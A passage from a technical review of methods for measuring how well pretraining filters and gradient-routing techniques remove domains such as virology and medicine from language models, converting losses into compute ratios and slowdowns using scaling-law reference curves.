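Lower leakage in a larger model also doesn't guarantee a lower exposure equivalent. If 20% of the labels are missing, the largest model trains on about eight times as much unlabelled Spanish as the smallest, so its leakage must be less than about an eighth of the smallest model's for its exposure equivalent to be lower.

Shilov and colleagues expect filtering to become less effective with scale. They cite research on data poisoning, in which attackers plant harmful documents in a training corpus. In that research, the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of documents that a filter misses, a larger corpus requires a more accurate filter, because the same number of missed documents is a smaller share of the total. The analogy is loose because attackers design poisoned documents to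 have a strong effect, whereas a missed virology paper is an ordinary document.

### Each curve serves one model size and one mix of data

Researchers who study test-set contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data, also train models on known amounts of particular text. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) pretrained dozens of models of different sizes on corpora with up to 316 copies of the test set of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The researchers fitted a curve of test loss against training compute for each number of copies. The curve's floor fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316. Almost every contaminated model had a test loss below the floor for uncontaminated models.

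No amount of clean training reaches those losses, so a researcher with only the uncontaminated curve couldn't convert them into compute. The loss floor depends on exposure, so exposure and compute aren't interchangeable. These models can't serve as a reference for removal experiments because they trained on the test questions, and their low losses must partly reflect memorization. An exposure equivalent needs fresh text from the same domain. But the same design, with several known amounts of data at each of several model sizes, would show how a reference curve changes as models grow.

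The effect of a given amount of data also depends on how much other data the model trains on. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* describes models with up to 1.6 billion parameters that saw some test examples as many as 144 times. With enough additional training data, the models could forget even examples repeated 144 times. A million tokens of Spanish may likewise have a different effect in a short training run than in a long one, so researchers can't safely apply a curve from a run with 466 million tokens of English to a run with ten times as much.

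### What a full curve costs

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The forward computation takes about two of them, a multiplication and an addition, and backpropagation takes about four. For a 64-million-parameter model trained on all 1.2 billion tokens of the bilingual stories, this gives:

*6 × (6.4 × 10⁷) × (1.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations*

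A graphics processor that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish the run in about 19 minutes. Reference models with little Spanish take fewer operations, about 1.8 × 10¹⁷, because the English is less than half of the corpus. One fully exposed run at each of the four model sizes takes about 6.2 × 10¹⁷ operations in total, and the largest model accounts for nearly three-quarters of that.

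Roland and colleagues trained models with up to 5 billion parameters, the largest on about 100 billion tokens. A run of that size takes about 3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 6,500 times as many as the 64-million-parameter run, and would take 87 days on the same processor. The forget domains make up 1% of this corpus, so training a model on none of the virology data takes almost as much compute as training one on all of it.

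They trained four models at this size: the baseline, a GRAM model, a filtered model that kept virology, and a model with removable adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained after the rest. They could train each only once. Eight reference models for a single forget domain would take twice the compute of those four runs. The baseline could serve as the reference model with full exposure. For cybersecurity, nuclear physics or the niche programming language, the filtered model could serve as the one with no exposure. That leaves six new runs for one domain, and other domains may need their own.

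### Choosing the amounts of forget text

The number of reference models needed depends on how widely the amounts of data are spaced. A curve for a removal method may have to cover a thousandfold range or more, since an exposure equivalent could be anywhere from a trace of the forget domain to all of it. Evenly spaced amounts would put almost every model at the high end, so multiplying the amount by a fixed factor each time makes more sense.

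The table below applies if the loss falls by the same amount each time the forget text is multiplied by a given factor, and if researchers draw straight lines on linear axes, as Shilov and colleagues do. Each number of reference models includes one trained on no forget text, and the rest span a thousandfold range in the amount of forget text.

| Factor between neighbouring amounts | Reference models | Largest overestimate from the straight line | Compute at 5 billion parameters |
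|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 86% | 1.5 × 10²² |
| 3.2 | 8 | 18% | 2.4 × 10²² |
| 2 | 12 | 6% | 3.6 × 10²² |

Under this assumption, plotting the amount on a logarithmic axis instead removes the error, and even the five-model curve might be good enough. The contamination study apparently spaced its copy counts by a factor of about 3.2, since its maximum of 316 copies is about 10 to the power 2.5.

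A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the interval between no exposure and the smallest amount of data tested must be handled separately. A good removal method may well produce a loss in that interval, and researchers can then report only an upper limit on the equivalent amount of data. They should therefore set the smallest amount below the exposure they would worry about, even if this leaves fewer points near the top of the range, where precision matters less.

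### Using one curve for several methods

The reference models don't depend on the removal method, so one curve can be used for SGTM, the earlier form of gradient routing and any number of unlearning methods, as long as the treated models have the same size, architecture and retain data as the reference models. Shilov and colleagues use one curve at each model size for all their SGTM runs, regardless of the share of missing labels. They don't report leakage for the earlier form of gradient routing, although the same curve would have converted its losses to leakage without any extra training.

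Some methods make it hard to keep the retain data equal. A GRAM model uses more parameters than the baseline when a module is active, so Roland and colleagues shorten its training to keep total compute equal, and it trains on slightly less general text. In their main experiment, they also sample text from each forget domain at three or four times its share of the corpus. A researcher computing leakage for such a model would have to decide whether a token used three times in training counts once or three times.

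Filtering experiments can supply some of the reference models without extra training, if researchers know how much forget text the filter missed. Roland and colleagues ran such an experiment with 400-million-parameter models, removing the labels from half of the training data. Each forget domain had about 20 million tokens, so the filtered model trained on about 10 million from each. It reached a forget compute ratio of 0.85, while GRAM reached 0.60 with the same labels missing. GRAM's exposure equivalent was therefore below 10 million tokens on average, and its leakage was below 1. A perfectly filtered model and the baseline would add points at zero and 20 million, but a precise estimate would need more models between zero and 10 million. The bilingual experiment had the same gap, because a filter that misses 1% of the Spanish provides a point at 7 million tokens, well above the 965,000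 in the worked example.

Such a run also gives a point on each of four curves, since the model has a known exposure to every domain. Covering all four domains could therefore take a quarter as many runs, if training on virology doesn't noticeably help with nuclear physics. Roland and colleagues suspect that training on one of their domains helps somewhat with the others, so researchers should vary the amount of data from each domain independently across runs instead of raising all four together.

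### Branching from a model without forget data

Most of the compute for a reference model goes into its general training, which is the same for every point on the curve. Researchers could avoid repeating most of that training by training one model on retain data alone, copying it, and continuing to train each copy on a different amount of forget text mixed with some retain text.

In the study by Roland and colleagues, each forget domain contains about 250 million tokens for the 5-billion-parameter model. Suppose that the largest branch trains on all of them, each smaller branch on half as many as the one before, and every branch on four tokens of retain text for each token of forget text. Together the branches train on less than 2.5 billion tokens, however many branches there are. This takes less than 7.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 2.5% of one full run, so producing the whole curve takes little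 more compute than training the retain-only model, which researchers may already have trained as an example of perfect filtering.

Roland and colleagues trained branches like these as an alternative way to produce models with different capabilities, but didn't build a reference curve from them. On their realistic data, the branched models performed much like models that had seen the forget text mixed in throughout training. The two approaches matched less closely on the children's stories. Fully fine-tuned branches had a compute ratio of 1.03 on the topics they were meant to keep and 0.87 on general stories, while filtered models that had seen the same topic throughout training had a ratio of 0.96 on both.

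The branches were therefore better at the special topic, perhaps because they had trained on it most recently, even though they were worse in general. A reference curve made from such branches would be too low and would make a treated model appear to have had less exposure than it really did, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety measurement.

Researchers could check for the problem with little extra work by comparing the baseline's forget loss with that of a branch trained on the same amount of forget text. The baseline has trained on the full amount in the ordinary way, so the two losses should match. If the branch's loss is lower, the curve needs a correction or a few full runs at smaller amounts, since the size of the error may change with the amount of forget text.

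## Conversions based on scaling laws across model sizes

Even with branching, researchers have to build each exposure curve around one forget domain. They can avoid this by training ordinary models of several sizes on the whole corpus, including the forget domain, and plotting their losses against training compute. The same few models provide a curve for every subject with held-out text, without any need to vary the amount of forget text. The largest model is usually the baseline, which the researchers need anyway.

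Researchers usually train the models at the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives roughly the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. Shilov and colleagues trained four such baselines on Wikipedia, with 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters. The largest took about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, 56 times as many as the smallest. The three smaller models together took about a third as much compute as the largest.

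They then fitted a power law in training compute, *ℓ = a·C^(−b)*, to the four losses and used it to convert each treated model's loss into a compute penalty (the percentage of baseline compute lost).

Shilov and colleagues fitted separate curves for biology, for related subjects (medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment) and for general knowledge (culture, geography and history). Models improve at different rates in different subjects, so a curve fitted to one subject would give the wrong amount of compute for another. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models on three corpora and measured their losses on exam questions. On one corpus, the loss on humanities questions was 29% higher than on science and technology questions at 10¹⁸ operations, but only about 3% higher at 10²⁰.

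The matching baseline is a very different model from the one behind an exposure equivalent. Suppose a filtered model with 254 million parameters has a biology penalty of 95%. The matching baseline has a twentieth of the compute, so it has about 57 million parameters and trained on about 1.1 billion tokens. About 42 million of those tokens were biology, which makes up 3.7% of the corpus. The filtered model trained on no articles labelled as biology, but it has more than four times as many parameters and trained on more than four times as much text. Its exposure equivalent would be close to zero, apart from any biology in articles with other labels, so the match mostly reflects its size and its training on other text.

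### Biology penalties on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, while the strict filter also removed articles on related subjects. All models had the same compute budget, so those with filtered data trained on more of the remaining text. The brackets in this table show the slowdowns that would round to the same percentage.

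| Method | Biology penalty | Biology slowdown | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 20-fold (18 to 22) | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 25-fold (22 to 29) | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 100-fold (67 to 200) | 38% | 5% |

Shilov and colleagues describe SGTM as only slightly better than the filters at removing biology, which matches the comparison of 99% with 95% and 96%. Measured by slowdown, it appears four or five times better. Both descriptions come from the same losses, and the gap in loss may be modest. If *b* were 0.05, a fourfold difference in compute would correspond to a loss about 7% higher.

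Percentages become less informative as they approach 100%. Going from 95% to 96% raises the slowdown by a quarter, but going from 98% to 99% doubles it. Rounding also matters much more near 100%. A penalty printed as 99% could mean a slowdown anywhere from 67-fold to 200-fold, while a penalty of 38% gives the slowdown to within about 2%. Large penalties are therefore better reported as multiples, or at least with another decimal place.

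The same problem affects a comparison of SGTM variants. A developer might want to keep the complete model for vetted users and delete the reserved parameters only for the public version. The standard SGTM model is poorly suited to this, because its biology penalty is already 85% before the deletion. That is a slowdown of nearly 7-fold, which the deletion multiplies by about 15. In another variant, Shilov and colleagues reserved more neurons and let labelled biology text update the embeddings and some of the other shared parameters. The penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards. A penalty of 88% is a slowdown of about 8-fold, compared with 20-fold for the 95% penalty from filtering, though they call the 88% "only modestly below" the 95%.

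The penalties on related subjects are easier to interpret. The strict filter removed the relevant articles, so its penalty was 67%, meaning that a baseline could do equally well with a third of the compute. SGTM kept those articles and had a smaller penalty, although it still did much worse than the weak filter. Even the weak filter had a 7% penalty, because biology articles help a model predict text about medicine and chemistry.

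The general-knowledge figures are too small to treat as precise. Shilov and colleagues give SGTM's penalty as 5% in some places and 6% in others. A value near 5.5% might explain both, and with *b* = 0.05 the difference is only about 0.05% in loss. The filters' negative penalties mean that the baseline would need 10% or 15% more compute to match them. Some of this gain, but probably not all, comes from the extra general text. Replacing the biology articles gives the weakly filtered model about 4% more text on other subjects. Near the compute-optimal ratio, 4% more text for a model of the same size is equivalent to about 4% more compute, which is less than half of the reported gain. The rest may come from not having to store biology, or it may be noise, since a 10% difference in compute changes loss by only about 0.5%.

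SGTM reached the general-knowledge loss of a baseline trained with 0.95 times the full compute, and the weak filter reached that of a baseline trained with 1.10 times. By this measure, SGTM is 5% behind the full-compute baseline and about 14% behind the weak filter. The second gap also matters to a developer choosing between SGTM and filtering.

### Slowdowns on medicine

Rathi and Radford applied the same kind of conversion to models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They trained a series of baselines on unfiltered educational web pages and matching series on filtered versions. For the largest models, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold, compared with more than 7,000-fold for token removal. Both slowdowns grew with the size of the model. (Their appendix defines the slowdown as the baseline's compute divided by the filtered model's, which is the reciprocal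 of these figures.)

Medical text scattered through other documents probably explains much of the gap between the two methods. According to their token classifier, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. The document filter classed 18% of documents as medical, so it kept more than half of all documents even though they contained some medical text. It also wasted data, because about half of the tokens it removed were not medical.

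The test text may have widened the gap. Rathi and Radford measured medical loss on PubMed research articles. They first used Claude Sonnet 4 to discard non-medical documents, then removed unrelated tokens with the same method they had used to label their token classifier's training data. The loss therefore mostly measures how well a model predicts the kind of token that the token filter blocks. The slowdown would probably be smaller on complete sentences, which also contain ordinary words that a filtered model can predict well.

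The 7,000-fold figure therefore doesn't show that token removal is 70 times as effective as SGTM. The Wikipedia experiment tested on whole articles, had a different forget domain and used a model one-seventh the size. If slowdowns grow with scale, the difference in size alone could explain much of the gap.

Slowdowns are more useful for comparing variants of one method on the same curve. In models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some token labels to imitate a worse classifier. The slowdown fell as a power law in the error rate, so the first few mistakes reduced it the most. They also tried starting to mask the medical tokens later in training. Waiting until 40% of the way through made filtering about ten times less effective.

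### Losses above the smallest baseline's

The largest slowdowns correspond to models smaller than any baseline on the curve. The four Wikipedia baselines cover a 56-fold range of compute, so they only cover penalties up to about 98.2% for the largest model. SGTM's 99% is outside this range, even if the unrounded figure was 98.5%. Rathi and Radford's models cover a range of about 870-fold, because the largest has about 29.5 times as many parameters as the smallest and was trained on about 29.5 times as much text. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a baseline with an eighth of the compute of the smallest model, which has 61 million parameters.

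Shilov and colleagues can still calculate a penalty for SGTM from their fitted formula. Rathi and Radford instead describe linear interpolation, which works only between measured points. They also write the baseline curve as a single power law, so presumably they extended a straight line past the smallest model. Their list of model settings includes a 13-million-parameter model, which they used as a weak classifier. A baseline of that size would extend the range to about 19,000-fold, enough to include the 7,000-fold result, but they describe their pretraining experiments as starting at 61 million parameters.

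The problem is worse for the smaller filtered models, which have fewer baselines below them in size. This table shows, for each model size, the largest slowdown that could be confirmed using a baseline of at least 61 million parameters.

| Filtered model's parameters | Largest slowdown within the measured range |
|---|---|
| 61 million | None |
| 113 million | 3.4-fold |
| 224 million | 13-fold |
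| 521 million | 73-fold |
| 1.03 billion | 285-fold |
| 1.8 billion | 870-fold |

At 61 million parameters, even a small slowdown is an extrapolation. The claim that filtering becomes more effective with scale therefore depends on extrapolated values for the smallest models with both methods, and for the largest models with token removal. The 30-fold slowdown for document filtering at 1.8 billion parameters is well within the fitted range.

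Extrapolation error affects only the part of the slowdown that lies outside the range. If the researchers extended the curve with an exponent *b₁*, and the true exponent there is *b₂*, an extrapolated factor of *r* should be *r^(b₁/b₂)*. For token removal, *r* is about 8. If the true curve is a third steeper than the extended one, the factor falls to 4.8 and the slowdown to about 4,100-fold. If it is a quarter shallower, the slowdown rises to about 14,000-fold. For SGTM, *r* is about 1.8, and a curve a third steeper would lower the slowdown from 100-fold to about 87-fold, which is less than the uncertainty from rounding the penalty to 99%.

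The true curve is probably steeper for small models, which would make the 7,000-fold estimate too high. If the loss has a floor, the curve on logarithmic axes is steeper far from the floor, where small models are, and flatter near it. Small models also have fewer layers and devote more of their parameters to embeddings. Rathi and Radford use a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and their settings imply that embeddings make up 11% of the parameters in the largest model but 73% in the smallest. By the same recipe, the baseline that matches a 7,000-fold slowdown would have only three layers and about 21 million parameters, around 94% of them in embeddings. Such a model would probably do worse than the trend from larger models predicts.

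Extrapolating scaling laws is normally a problem when researchers use small models to predict the performance of models too large for them to train. Here, the missing baselines are the smallest models, which need the least compute. Training a 21-million-parameter baseline would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, or a few minutes on a single graphics processor. Anyone reporting a large slowdown should add smaller baselines until the curve includes the treated model's loss.

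Without those baselines, it is safest to report the results as lower limits, which are 870-fold for token removal and 56-fold for SGTM. These limits still put token removal far ahead of document filtering and SGTM ahead of both Wikipedia filters.

### Slowdowns that grow with scale

A growing slowdown means that the filtered models' loss on the forget domain falls more slowly with compute than the baselines' loss does. Rathi and Radford based their analysis partly on the work of Held and colleagues, who compare two losses at equal compute instead of two amounts of compute at equal loss. If both losses follow power laws, their ratio does too:

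*G(C) = γ·C^(Δβ)*

Here *γ* is the initial gap, and *Δβ* is the baseline's exponent minus the treated model's. A positive *Δβ* means the gap widens with scale. The slowdown is *G^(1/b)*, where *b* is the baseline's exponent, so it grows in proportion to *C^(Δβ/b)*. If the baseline's exponent is 0.05 and the filtered models' is 0.04, the ratio of the losses rises by only 7% over an 870-fold range of compute, while the slowdown nearly quadruples.

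Held and colleagues warn that these laws need roughly straight lines on logarithmic axes, a wide enough range of sizes and little variation from anything other than scale. They interpret the sign of *Δβ* only if it is statistically significant when they refit the law to resampled data. The ratio at equal compute needs no extrapolation below the smallest baseline, because each filtered model has a baseline of the same size, so it would be a good check on the claim that filtering improves with scale. If the ratio of the medical losses rises steadily from 61 million parameters to 1.8 billion, the trend is real even if some of the slowdowns are inaccurate.

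As long as their loss on medical text, the forget domain, keeps falling, larger filtered models predict it better than smaller ones. The slowdown still grows because the baselines improve faster. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations and filtering slows it 7,000-fold. On medical text, it would still match a baseline trained with 1.4 × 10²² operations, nearly five times the compute of the largest models in the GRAM experiments. Whether that is safe depends on what such a baseline can do, so a developer should report the matching amount of compute as well as the ratio.

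The trend may also not continue. Rathi and Radford suggest that sufficiently capable models might learn dangerous skills from the few examples a filter misses, or from examples in a prompt, which would make filtering less effective again. Shilov and colleagues share this concern and warn that their 95% penalty may make filtering look more adequate than it would be for a frontier model.

It is also unclear whether the growth comes from larger models or from more text, since compute-optimal training increases both. Held and colleagues separated the two when they compared losses on different national varieties of English. Increasing model size on a fixed amount of text changed the gaps between varieties, much as compute-optimal scaling did, while adding text at a fixed model size lowered all the losses but left the gaps almost unchanged. If the same holds for filtering, training a small model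 on far more than 20 tokens per parameter may not produce the larger slowdown expected from the extra compute.

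## Shortcuts that use one training run or one reference point

A developer who can't train several reference models can use the baseline's own training run instead. During training, the baseline's loss falls from that of random guessing to its final value, so measuring it at regular intervals gives a reference curve with little computation beyond the measurements themselves. Roland and colleagues use this shortcut throughout their study and report their results as compute ratios, where 0.5 means that a model does as well as the baseline did halfway through its training.

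### Calculating a compute ratio

Roland and colleagues repeat the same four steps for each domain:

1. They measure the baseline's loss on held-out text from the domain about 100 times, at equal intervals over the run.
2. They fit the power law introduced earlier, *L(s) = A·(s + s₀)^(−b)*, to these measurements. The fit minimizes the squared errors in the logarithm of the loss, so a 1% error counts equally anywhere on the curve.
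3. They measure a treated model's loss once, at the end of its training, and convert it into a number of baseline steps.
4. They convert the baseline's own final loss with the same formula, and divide the treated model's steps by the result.

If *ℓ* is the treated model's final loss and *ℓ₀* is the baseline's, the compute ratio is:

*[(A/ℓ)^(1/b) − s₀] / [(A/ℓ₀)^(1/b) − s₀]*

When *s₀* is negligible, this is the reciprocal of the slowdown, *(ℓ₀/ℓ)^(1/b)*.

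Because the power law has no constant floor, a treated model that beats the baseline on a domain it keeps gets a ratio above 1. The largest GRAM model scored 1.51 on virology, which means the baseline would need about 51% more training to match it. Nobody trained the baseline for that long, so the figure depends on the fitted curve continuing past the last measurement. If the true curve flattens towards a floor, the baseline would need more than 51% extra training.

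The error bars leave out the uncertainty in the curve that Roland and colleagues fit to the pooled baseline runs. They did three such runs at each size up to 800 million parameters. If all three finished with losses 0.5% too low, every ratio would be about 10% too low (for *b* = 0.05), and the error bars would not reflect this. This matters less when comparing two methods, because both share the error. At 2 and 5 billion parameters they did only one run of each kind, so those ratios have no error bars.

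### Why a model that never saw a topic scores above zero

According to Roland and colleagues, an ideal model would have a compute ratio of 0 on everything it is meant to forget. In practice, even perfect filtering doesn't come close. The filtered model that scored 0.65 on children's stories about a deadline or time limit, mentioned earlier, had kept stories about aliens. GRAM scored 0.61 with only its alien module active. When Roland and colleagues removed all four special topics, the ratios were:

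| Forgotten topic | Filtering | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline or time limit | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Alien encounters | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Bygone eras | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The ratios are high because most of the text in each baseline training step is about other topics, and the filtered model was trained on that text too. After 64% of its training, the baseline had learned more about deadlines than the filtered model but less about stories in general, and the two losses happened to be equal.

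The useful zero point is therefore the ratio of a perfectly filtered model, which differs by topic. The scale runs from 0.64 (no exposure) to 1 (full exposure) for deadlines, but only from 0.90 to 1 for bygone eras. The 90% interval for the filtered model is about ±0.015 for both topics, so a small amount of leakage would be much harder to detect for bygone eras.

A ratio below the filtered model's can come from noise or from a model that is weaker overall, so it doesn't mean that the method removed more than filtering did. GRAM scores slightly lower than filtering on deadlines, but it also scores slightly lower on general stories (0.94 compared with 0.96, averaged over all configurations), and the error bars are wide enough to explain much of the difference. DEMix, the older modular design, is an extreme case because it did badly on everything. Its average ratio on forgotten topics was by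 far the lowest, at 0.26, but it also scored only 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep.

The zero point varies even more on realistic data. An 800-million-parameter GRAM model that kept only virology scored 0.76 on cybersecurity, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.07 on Lisp, the niche programming language. The general training text included ordinary scientific papers, which probably help a model predict papers about security or physics. Code in mainstream languages seems to have helped much less with Lisp. The three ratios average 0.49, which is not close to any of them.

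The Lisp ratio, 0.07 ± 0.03, is also the least certain of the three relative to its size. With 100 equally spaced measurements, a ratio of 0.07 falls near the seventh measurement, so only a few points determine that part of the curve. Half the measurements fall in the second half of the run, where the loss changes slowly. Measuring more often at the start would help with domains like Lisp.

Across all five configurations at this size, the average forget ratio was 0.53 for filtering, 0.54 for GRAM and 0.51 for LoRA, which trains removable adapters after the rest of the model. MaxEnt had the lowest average, 0.46, but fine-tuning later restored most of what it had suppressed.

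The zero point also affects how to read the experiment with half the labels missing, where the forget ratio was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Compared directly, GRAM's ratio is 29% lower than filtering's. In another experiment, a filtered model of the same size with perfect labels scored 0.50, though that figure covers only three of the four domains because the model kept virology. If the zero point was also about 0.50 here, the missing labels raised the ratio by 0.35 for filtering and by 0.10 for GRAM, so GRAM's increase would be about 70% smaller than filtering's.

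### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, increasing the training text in proportion to the number of parameters. Every model kept virology, so these forget ratios average the other three domains:

| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
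| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

The ratio falls steadily for all three methods, and the ratio for GRAM approaches the ratio for filtering. Roland and colleagues suspect that most of a small baseline's improvement in any domain comes from general language skills, which a filtered model also acquires. A larger baseline has already learned more of these skills, so more of its improvement comes from specialist text that the filtered model isn't trained on.

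Roland and colleagues add that the larger models are still better at the forgotten domains in absolute terms. A filtered model with 50 million parameters matches a baseline trained with about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ operations, while one with 5 billion parameters matches a baseline trained with about 1.3 × 10²¹. The matching compute rose about 6,500-fold, even though the ratio fell by more than a third.

Expressed as slowdowns, the filtering results grow from 1.5-fold to 2.4-fold. These are much smaller than the 20-fold slowdown for biology on Wikipedia or the 30-fold slowdown for document filtering on medicine. The subjects and test texts differ, but the conversion method also contributes to the gap. The two studies with the larger slowdowns compared a filtered model with smaller baselines, each trained at the compute-optimal ratio. Such a baseline reaches a given loss with less compute than a large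 model partway through its run, so the filtered model appears further behind.

A common formula for loss shows how large this effect can be. With *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, it is:

*L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

Suppose that *α* and *β* are both 0.34, so that *A/N^α* and *B/D^β* are equal for a compute-optimal model. A compute-optimal baseline with a hundredth of the compute has a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the training text, which makes both fractions 2.2 times as large. A full-size baseline partway through training has the same *A/N^α* as at the end, so its loss is equally high when its *B/D^β* is 3.4 times as large as at the end, which is after about 1/36 of its training. The same loss is therefore a 100-fold slowdown when compared with the smaller compute-optimal baseline and a 36-fold slowdown when compared with the partly trained full-size one.

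Details of training can also move the ratio as much as removing data does. To save memory, Roland and colleagues add up the gradients from several small batches before each update. They trained two 200-million-parameter baselines on all the data, one that mixed domains within each update and one that used a single domain at a time. The single-domain baseline scored 0.95 relative to the mixed one on general text, but only 0.76 on the specialist text it was meant to learn.

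This affects the scaling results, because all the baselines used mixed updates but the treated models used them only at 5 billion parameters. The switch to mixed updates helps explain GRAM's odd score of 1.51 on virology at that size, but it probably doesn't explain the downward trend in forget ratios. In the 200-million-parameter test, switching changed GRAM's forget ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69 and left LoRA's at 0.61, though each result comes from a single run.

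### Checkpoints from before the learning rate has decayed

Another problem with a curve taken from one run is that a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from the middle of the run is worse than a model whose whole training was planned to end at that point. Developers usually keep the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the parameters, high for much of training so that the model learns quickly, and lower it towards the end so that the parameters settle. A checkpoint from the middle of the run hasn't had this final phase.

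Roland and colleagues keep the learning rate constant until the last 10% of steps, then lower it. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) describes a sharp drop in loss when the learning rate falls at the end of a run like this. Intermediate checkpoints are also worse than finished runs of the same length under another common schedule, which lowers the rate gradually along a cosine curve. *ZEMA* (2026), a paper on a new training algorithm, cautions that in its own results on children's stories, the loss after 0.4 billion tokens of a 3.2-billion-token run is not what a run planned to stop at 0.4 billion would have produced.

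*Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of the size of the effect. A 610-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter, with the learning rate lowered to zero, had a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 tokens per parameter with the rate lowered only to a tenth of its peak. Completing the decay therefore reduced the loss more than training on 2.5 times as much data. A checkpoint still at the full learning rate might be even further behind. But the benefit grows with training length, so it is probably smaller at the 20 tokens per parameter that Roland and colleagues use.

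The bias is most serious for the simplest shortcut, which is to pick the saved baseline checkpoint whose loss is nearest to the treated model's. Suppose that lowering the learning rate reduces the loss by 3%, and that *b* is 0.05 for finished runs. Take a treated model equivalent to a finished baseline run 30% as long. Its learning rate has decayed, but the checkpoints' rates haven't, so its loss matches the checkpoint at 54% of the run. A treated model equivalent to a finished run between 50% and 100% as long would match a checkpoint in the last 10%. This shortcut therefore overstates what the treated model still knows, and it can hardly distinguish a mild intervention from none.

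The compute ratio avoids much of this error, because the fourth step of the calculation converts the baseline's final loss with the same curve. In the example, a curve fitted only to the checkpoints from before the decay would convert the treated model's loss to 54% of the run and the baseline's final loss to 181%. Dividing the first by the second gives the correct 30%. The errors cancel exactly only if the decay lowers both losses by the same percentage and *s₀* is negligible. The real fit also includes about ten measurements from the decay phase, which pull the end of the curve down and probably make it slightly too steep.

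If the baseline has a constant learning rate for most of its run, researchers can remove the bias with a modest amount of extra training. They take a checkpoint from the constant phase, train it briefly while lowering the rate to zero, and treat the result as a finished run of that length. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, models trained this way matched models trained separately with a cosine schedule when the final phase took about 20% of the steps. At that percentage, producing finished runs 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25% as long as the baseline's would take extra training equal to about 19% of the baseline run. Averaging the parameters of recent checkpoints takes almost no extra compute and removes part of the bias, but the averaged models still had somewhat higher losses.

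There is some evidence that intermediate checkpoints are good enough without correction. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) collected losses from 485 models and used smaller models to predict the losses of the largest. Including intermediate checkpoints made the predictions considerably better than using only the ends of runs, as long as the very beginning of training was left out. But it considers a 4% error in loss about as good as such predictions get. An error of that size is acceptable for many decisions about how to train a model, but with *b* = 0.05 it changes a slowdown by a factor of 2.2. A bias of 3% could easily go unnoticed in this study and still spoil a conversion into compute.

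### One reference loss and a borrowed exponent

Sometimes even the checkpoints are missing, and a researcher has only the final losses of the baseline and the treated model. The slowdown formula, *(L/L₀)^(1/b)*, then needs a value of *b* from somewhere else, such as a published scaling law. This table shows how much the choice matters:

| Treated model's loss, compared with the baseline's | Slowdown if *b* = 0.04 | Slowdown if *b* = 0.05 | Slowdown if *b* = 0.07 |
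|---|---|---|---|
| 5% higher | 3.4-fold | 2.7-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 20% higher | 95-fold | 38-fold | 13.5-fold |
| 50% higher | 25,000-fold | 3,300-fold | 330-fold |

For a loss 20% above the baseline's, the highest estimate is seven times the lowest, and measuring the two losses more carefully would not narrow this range. A borrowed exponent causes less error when the gap in loss is small. Based on the 5% row, the slowdown is probably between twofold and fourfold.

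Choshen and colleagues tested a similar kind of borrowing. They took the model-size part of the scaling law from earlier research and estimated the rest from the checkpoints of a single model. For the OLMo family, this predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model from a 1-billion-parameter one with an error below 1%. For the OPT family, the error in predicting the loss of a 175-billion-parameter model was 37% from an 8.7-billion-parameter model and 15% from a 30-billion-parameter one. With *b* = 0.05, an error of 1% changes a slowdown by a factor of 1.2, and an error of 15% changes it by a factor of 16. A researcher with only one model can't tell how large an error to expect.

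The single reference loss may be misleading if the baseline was badly trained. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that tuning only the learning rate in a widely used recipe for a 100-million-parameter model made training up to twice as fast. A treated model compared with the original recipe instead of the tuned one could therefore seem to have lost as little as half the compute it really had.

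### Rankings from one point, and what a second point adds

One reference point is enough to rank removal methods applied to models of the same size and tested on the same text. Loss falls with more training on every reference curve, so the model with the higher forget loss always has the larger slowdown, whatever the exponent. The raw losses already give this ranking, so converting them to slowdowns adds nothing to it.

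A ranking across domains needs a separate exponent for each domain. Suppose a filtered model's loss is 10% above the baseline's on virology and 12% above it on cybersecurity. With the same exponent for both, cybersecurity has the larger slowdown. But if *b* is 0.04 for virology and 0.07 for cybersecurity, virology has the larger slowdown, at 11-fold compared with 5-fold for cybersecurity.

Rankings at one model size usually hold at a larger size. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 25 corpora and compared the corpora in pairs by the models' scores on ten multiple-choice tests. The ranking at 150 million parameters matched the ranking at 1 billion parameters for about 80% of pairs. Eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes did no better for the same compute. Intermediate checkpoints ranked the corpora as well as finished models trained with the same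 compute.

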